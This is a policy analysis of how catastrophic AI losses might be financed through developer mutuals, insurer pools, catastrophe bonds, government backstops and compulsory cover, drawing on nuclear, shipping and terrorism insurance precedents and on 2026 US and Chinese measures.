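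In a companion paper, Trout suggests that the government charge developers for that support and return the fees to the industry as research funding. It would distribute the money through *quadratic financing*, which favours projects with many backers. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project given $1 million by each of four developers receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, while a project given $4 million by one developer receives only $4 million. The formula suits research that helps everyone but that no single company wants to fund, though developers could exploit it by agreeing to back one another's projects.

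### Few reactors, many deployments

CSIS objects that the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places, under one regulator, and that an accident at one of them causes a single local disaster. AI runs inside millions of business processes at tens of thousands of organisations, and one defect can cause losses at thousands of them. A version of Price-Anderson for AI would therefore need a new way to decide which events count and who bears the first part of the loss.

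The objection is weaker when applied to the question of who contributes. Trout's scheme would collect money from the developers of the most advanced models, and there are fewer such developers than reactors. Thousands of hospitals may use a model, but they would not have to join the scheme.

The objection is much stronger when it comes to deciding what happened. Everyone would know which reactor had melted down, but after an engineered epidemic, investigators might find that the culprits had used three companies' models and a textbook. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies the event. It points to the dispute over Merck's NotPetya losses as a warning. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and one day before a state supreme court was due to hear the case.

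With few contributors, each would also owe a large share that it might be unable to pay after a catastrophe, a problem CSIS does not raise. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times what a reactor owes. If the catastrophe bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would owe $5 billion each. Most other reactors could keep selling electricity after an accident to pay their share, but after an AI catastrophe, customers might abandon every developer at once, or governments might switch off similar models.

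*Catastrophic Liability (2025)* defends the comparison with civilian nuclear power but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. The nuclear scheme seems like a good model for making an industry share a loss, but not for estimating how much a few AI developers could pay.

### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual pays valid claims against its members, first from their premiums. If those run short, it can demand more from members or draw on reinsurance.

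Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers a mutual the best arrangement for catastrophic AI risk. A mutual addresses insurers' reluctance to provide the money. It also addresses their ignorance of the technology, because developers could lend it engineers who understand the models. Each member would have a reason to inspect the others, since it would help pay for their mistakes. Unlike a developer's own captive, a mutual would not answer to the one company it was inspecting.

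Nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost their job. A mutual can therefore be strict with its members, although this one had the backing of a government regulator.

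An older model comes from shipping, where shipowners' mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, cover oil spills, collisions and injuries. Members pay a yearly contribution and may owe more after a bad year. The main clubs also share their largest claims and buy reinsurance together. CSIS explains that nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without such cover, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies could keep most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by denying them insurance. Much of the model's appeal for AI is that membership could become almost compulsory without identical laws in every country, if big customers and cloud companies refused to deal with uninsured developers.

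But the clubs insure thousands of ships, which mostly have accidents separately. Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion claim. A developer on its own would need $5 billion to cover its claim, but a mutual could cover any single claim if each of the five put in $1 billion. The chance of two or more claims in the same year is only about 0.1%. If a shared weakness leads to claims against all five, however, the claims total $25 billion and the mutual can pay each member only $1 billion, which is no more than it put in.

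A mutual owned by rival developers could also become a cartel. US law already exempts insurers from much of federal competition law, but not from its rules against boycotts. Trout says the mutual therefore could not arbitrarily keep a developer out, though it might still set conditions that favor its founders.

### A pool of insurers

In a pool, many insurers each take a fixed share of the same policy. If 40 insurers take $50 million each, they can offer a developer $2 billion of coverage, and each pays at most $50 million in a total loss. When someone makes a valid claim, the insurers pay first, in proportion to their shares.

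A pool makes the largest possible loss bearable for each insurer. It also removes the winner's curse, because the insurers don't bid against one another. They can share the cost of engineers and inspections too. ANI bases its nuclear premiums partly on an engineering score from its own inspections. But a pool is also a monopoly, so it may charge too much.

Insurers could use a second kind of pool to cover the losses of the deployers they insure. If 20 insurers pooled the policies they had sold to 1,000 hospital groups that use the same model, each insurer would owe $50 million after a defect in that model, however many of the groups were its own customers. The total would still be $1 billion, so pooling protects an insurer that has many of the groups as customers but doesn't reduce the total capital the insurers need.

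Leung and colleagues propose that this kind of pool pay out when total claims from a named provider's failure pass a threshold. They think its boundaries would be hard to draw, because almost any company may use AI. Insurers with the most exposure would also be the most eager to join. A pool for developers avoids both problems, but insurers may not form one voluntarily. Trout proposes that the government threaten to force them to form one.

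### An AI catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil explain how one might work for AI. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors every year. If the disaster happened, some or all of the invested money would go towards the developer's losses.

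They set the yearly payment, as a share of the money invested, with this formula:

payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

The multiple is the investors' reward for taking the risk. Past bonds suggest a multiple of roughly 2 to 5, with higher values for new or poorly modelled dangers. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a payment of 10% to 14%.

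Suppose a $500 million bond pays 12% a year, and investors face an estimated 2% chance each year of losing everything. The developer pays $60 million a year. Investors lose $10 million a year on average, so they expect to gain $50 million, plus interest on the safe assets. They would break even if the true chance of disaster were 12%, six times the estimate.

A cautious insurer with the capital costs used earlier could offer the same cover for about $49 million a year before expenses. The bond offers no savings, because investors put up the full amount in advance, but it draws on money from outside the insurance industry. Bloomberg Law's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025) puts the whole market for such bonds at $55 billion.

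An AI bond would start much smaller. Reti and Weil suppose five developers might each pay $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is no more than Trout expects a single insurer to sell. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if governments required the cover.

Wildfire bonds still carry a high cost of capital because wildfire models are less mature than those for wind and earthquakes, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025). Models of AI catastrophes hardly exist. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought AI catastrophe bonds at a plausible price, AI might be more dangerous than developers and regulators assume. A lack of buyers might also mean that investors didn't understand what would trigger a payout.

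The hardest part of designing a bond for an AI developer is choosing the trigger for payment. A court judgment matches the developer's loss closely but may take years. Industry-wide losses are harder to dispute, but with that trigger a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a rival's mistake. A trigger based on a measurement, such as the length of an outage, allows quick payment but may have little to do with the harm.

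Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 hospital groups for up to $1 million each, with an eight-hour waiting period for outages. It sponsors a $500 million bond that pays if the shared provider is offline for at least 48 hours in a row.

| Event | Insurer owes | Bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| 72-hour outage | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 40-hour outage | $1 billion | $0 |
| Bad update that harms patients but causes no outage | $1 billion | $0 |
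| 50-hour outage, but every group switches to a backup within an hour | $0 | $500 million |

A shorter threshold would fix the second row but not the third, which is the more dangerous failure. This mismatch is the basis risk that also affects performance guarantees. Jamaica's $150 million hurricane bond, for example, paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl devastated parts of the island in 2024. In 2025, Hurricane Melissa met the bond's payout conditions, and investors were set to lose their entire investment.

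Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured failure would set the money aside and a court would later decide whether to release it. They also suggest that a developer's yearly payment rise or fall with an independent index of its safety. This might reward careful developers, but someone would first have to build a reliable index. The proposal would create demand for quantifying AI risk, which is what Reti's startup does. Trout and colleagues caution that a bond can't replace inspections and audits, because investors rely on them to price it.

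Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down technology shares, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would lose money on them just when their other holdings fell. Reti and Weil think some would bet against technology shares to protect themselves, but the cost would reduce their return.

Leung and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, nobody had issued a bond against the failure of an AI model, mainly because there was no accepted trigger. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose similar bonds for everyday AI systems, with yields that rise as a system becomes less predictable. Bonds for data centers are also under discussion. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* describes demand from lenders who want protection against fires,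 floods and cancelled projects. Like property insurance, those bonds would cover the buildings but not losses caused by the models running in them.

### A government backstop

Governments can carry a rare loss more cheaply than insurers because they can borrow after the event instead of holding capital beforehand. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing an entire $100 billion layer gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A private insurer that held the full amount would need a yearly premium of about $8.9 billion, mostly to pay for holding the capital. A government could charge $1 billion a year and break even in the long run.

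It could also prevent a wider shutdown. Trout and colleagues write that when insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans, which grounded flights and halted projects. The attacks caused about $56 billion in direct losses of life and property, in today's money, but they cite an estimate of $150 billion with lost economic output included.

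The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002 brought American insurers back. They pay first, and the government contributes only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Under the 2019 renewal, each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80% of the rest, and the scheme covers at most $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government would pay the other $800 million.

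The government charges nothing in advance and recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. If the attack was small enough for the industry to have borne the loss, the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid. After a larger attack, part of the recovery is optional.

Britain's scheme, Pool Re, dates from 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Its member insurers charge for terrorism cover and pass premiums to the pool. After an attack that the Treasury certifies, each member pays up to its own retention, and the pool's reserves pay next. If the reserves run out, the Treasury supplies the rest and the pool repays it from later premiums.

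Both schemes have expanded to cover some cyberattacks, which suggests that a government could adapt them to AI. As they stand, neither would cover a faulty update, because they cover terrorism, which requires intent.

Trout and colleagues call TRIA a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. TRIA's surcharge does little to prevent this, since careful and careless customers pay the same rate. An AI backstop that charged developers in advance, according to their risk, would discourage carelessness more. Trout and colleagues add that the government already backs the AI industry in effect, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it promised help openly, it could demand security measures in return. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous models, since insurers can't run those tests themselves.

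CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that, in that case, the backstop would never have to pay out. But a free backstop could still make developers less careful, even if it never paid out.

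### Should developers have to buy cover?

Developers may not buy cover voluntarily if they could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. In 2025, Trout compared two ways to require such insurance.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
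| What it covers | Mostly everyday harms | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named risks |
| Who may sell it | Anyone, including a developer's captive | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no captives |

Trout prefers the narrow version because insurers could owe too much to learn from claims alone, so they would have to study the models beforehand. Under the broad version, they would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about other risks from claims as they came in. Few insurers would sell as much cover as the narrow version requires, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to impose a pool of insurers if they didn't.

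Trout works for AIUC but reports doing the research before joining. AIUC sells insurance against everyday failures, so it would probably gain more from the broad mandate that Trout rejects.

One worry is that insured developers would take less care. Trout's best evidence against this comes from pollution insurance. Insuring small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase it, but insuring disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. However, there are many storage tanks and engineers know why they leak, while insurers don't yet know as much about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will set premiums in a way that encourages AI safety. Trout answers that even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage it from expanding recklessly. That would slow the riskiest activity,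 but it would not reward a developer for doing the same work more safely.

Compulsory cover could also entrench the largest companies. Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A technology giant could easily afford that, but a new rival might not be able to. Trout would exempt companies below the frontier and perhaps adjust the required limit to a developer's activity. Banning captives would also help, since only the largest companies can readily insure themselves. Even so, a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to buy cover from a mutual that its rivals founded.

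A third concern is that governments would leave safety to insurers and never develop the expertise to regulate AI. Trout calls this concern warranted but replies that private rules sometimes lead to public ones, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. The nuclear precedent offers limited reassurance because insurers inspected reactors alongside a powerful public regulator, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do without one.

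### What governments did in 2026

None of the American bills that CSIS describes would require developers to buy insurance. Most concern outside checks on AI systems, which insurers could use:

- Connecticut passed a law in June that allows up to five licensed organisations to verify AI systems in a pilot starting in July 2027. Courts would give their findings some weight as evidence.
- California's Senate Bill 813 would protect certified systems from some liability, and a companion bill would oversee AI auditors.
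- Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August, would presume that the owner of a verified system is not liable for the risks checked.
- Illinois and New York now require audits of the most advanced developers but do not license the auditors.

CSIS favours licensed verifiers, an idea from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper. Verification could give underwriters the information they lack. But Trout and colleagues warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate, because that would replace liability insurance with a cruder arrangement. A developer with immunity would have little need for a mutual, and the people it harmed would have no policy to claim on.

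China has chosen to expand insurance directly. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for specialised policies and a national system of risk reserves, starting in three regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for generative AI that infringes copyright, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation.

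Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the whole industry. That figure covers every favoured technology, from computer chips to nuclear fusion, so it does not show how much AI cover companies bought. PICC's policy also covers ordinary losses. State reserves could make such policies cheaper and more common, but CSIS does not say how much the reserves would pay after a catastrophe.

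### The four arrangements compared

Leung and colleagues compared possible responses to the failure of a widely used model. They expect mutuals to form first, followed by pools, bonds and finally a government backstop, because the later ones need more loss data or political agreement. The table adapts their comparison to include catastrophes for which a developer is liable, but the moral hazard ratings are theirs.

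| Arrangement | Who pays first | What triggers payment | Obstacle it eases | Moral hazard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer mutual | Members, through premiums | A valid claim against a member | Too little cover for sale, and insurers' lack of expertise | Moderate | One cause hits every member |
| Pool of insurers | Insurers, by agreed share | A valid claim, or total claims above a threshold | A loss too large for one insurer | Moderate | Insurers refuse to join, or only the most exposed do |
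| Catastrophe bond | Investors, from money already set aside | A measured event, a court judgment or an industry-wide loss | Too little capital within insurance | Low | The trigger misses the real loss |
| Government backstop | Private insurers, then taxpayers | An official certifies the event and losses pass a threshold | A loss too large for private capital | Highest | Free protection dulls care, or a dispute over certification delays payment |
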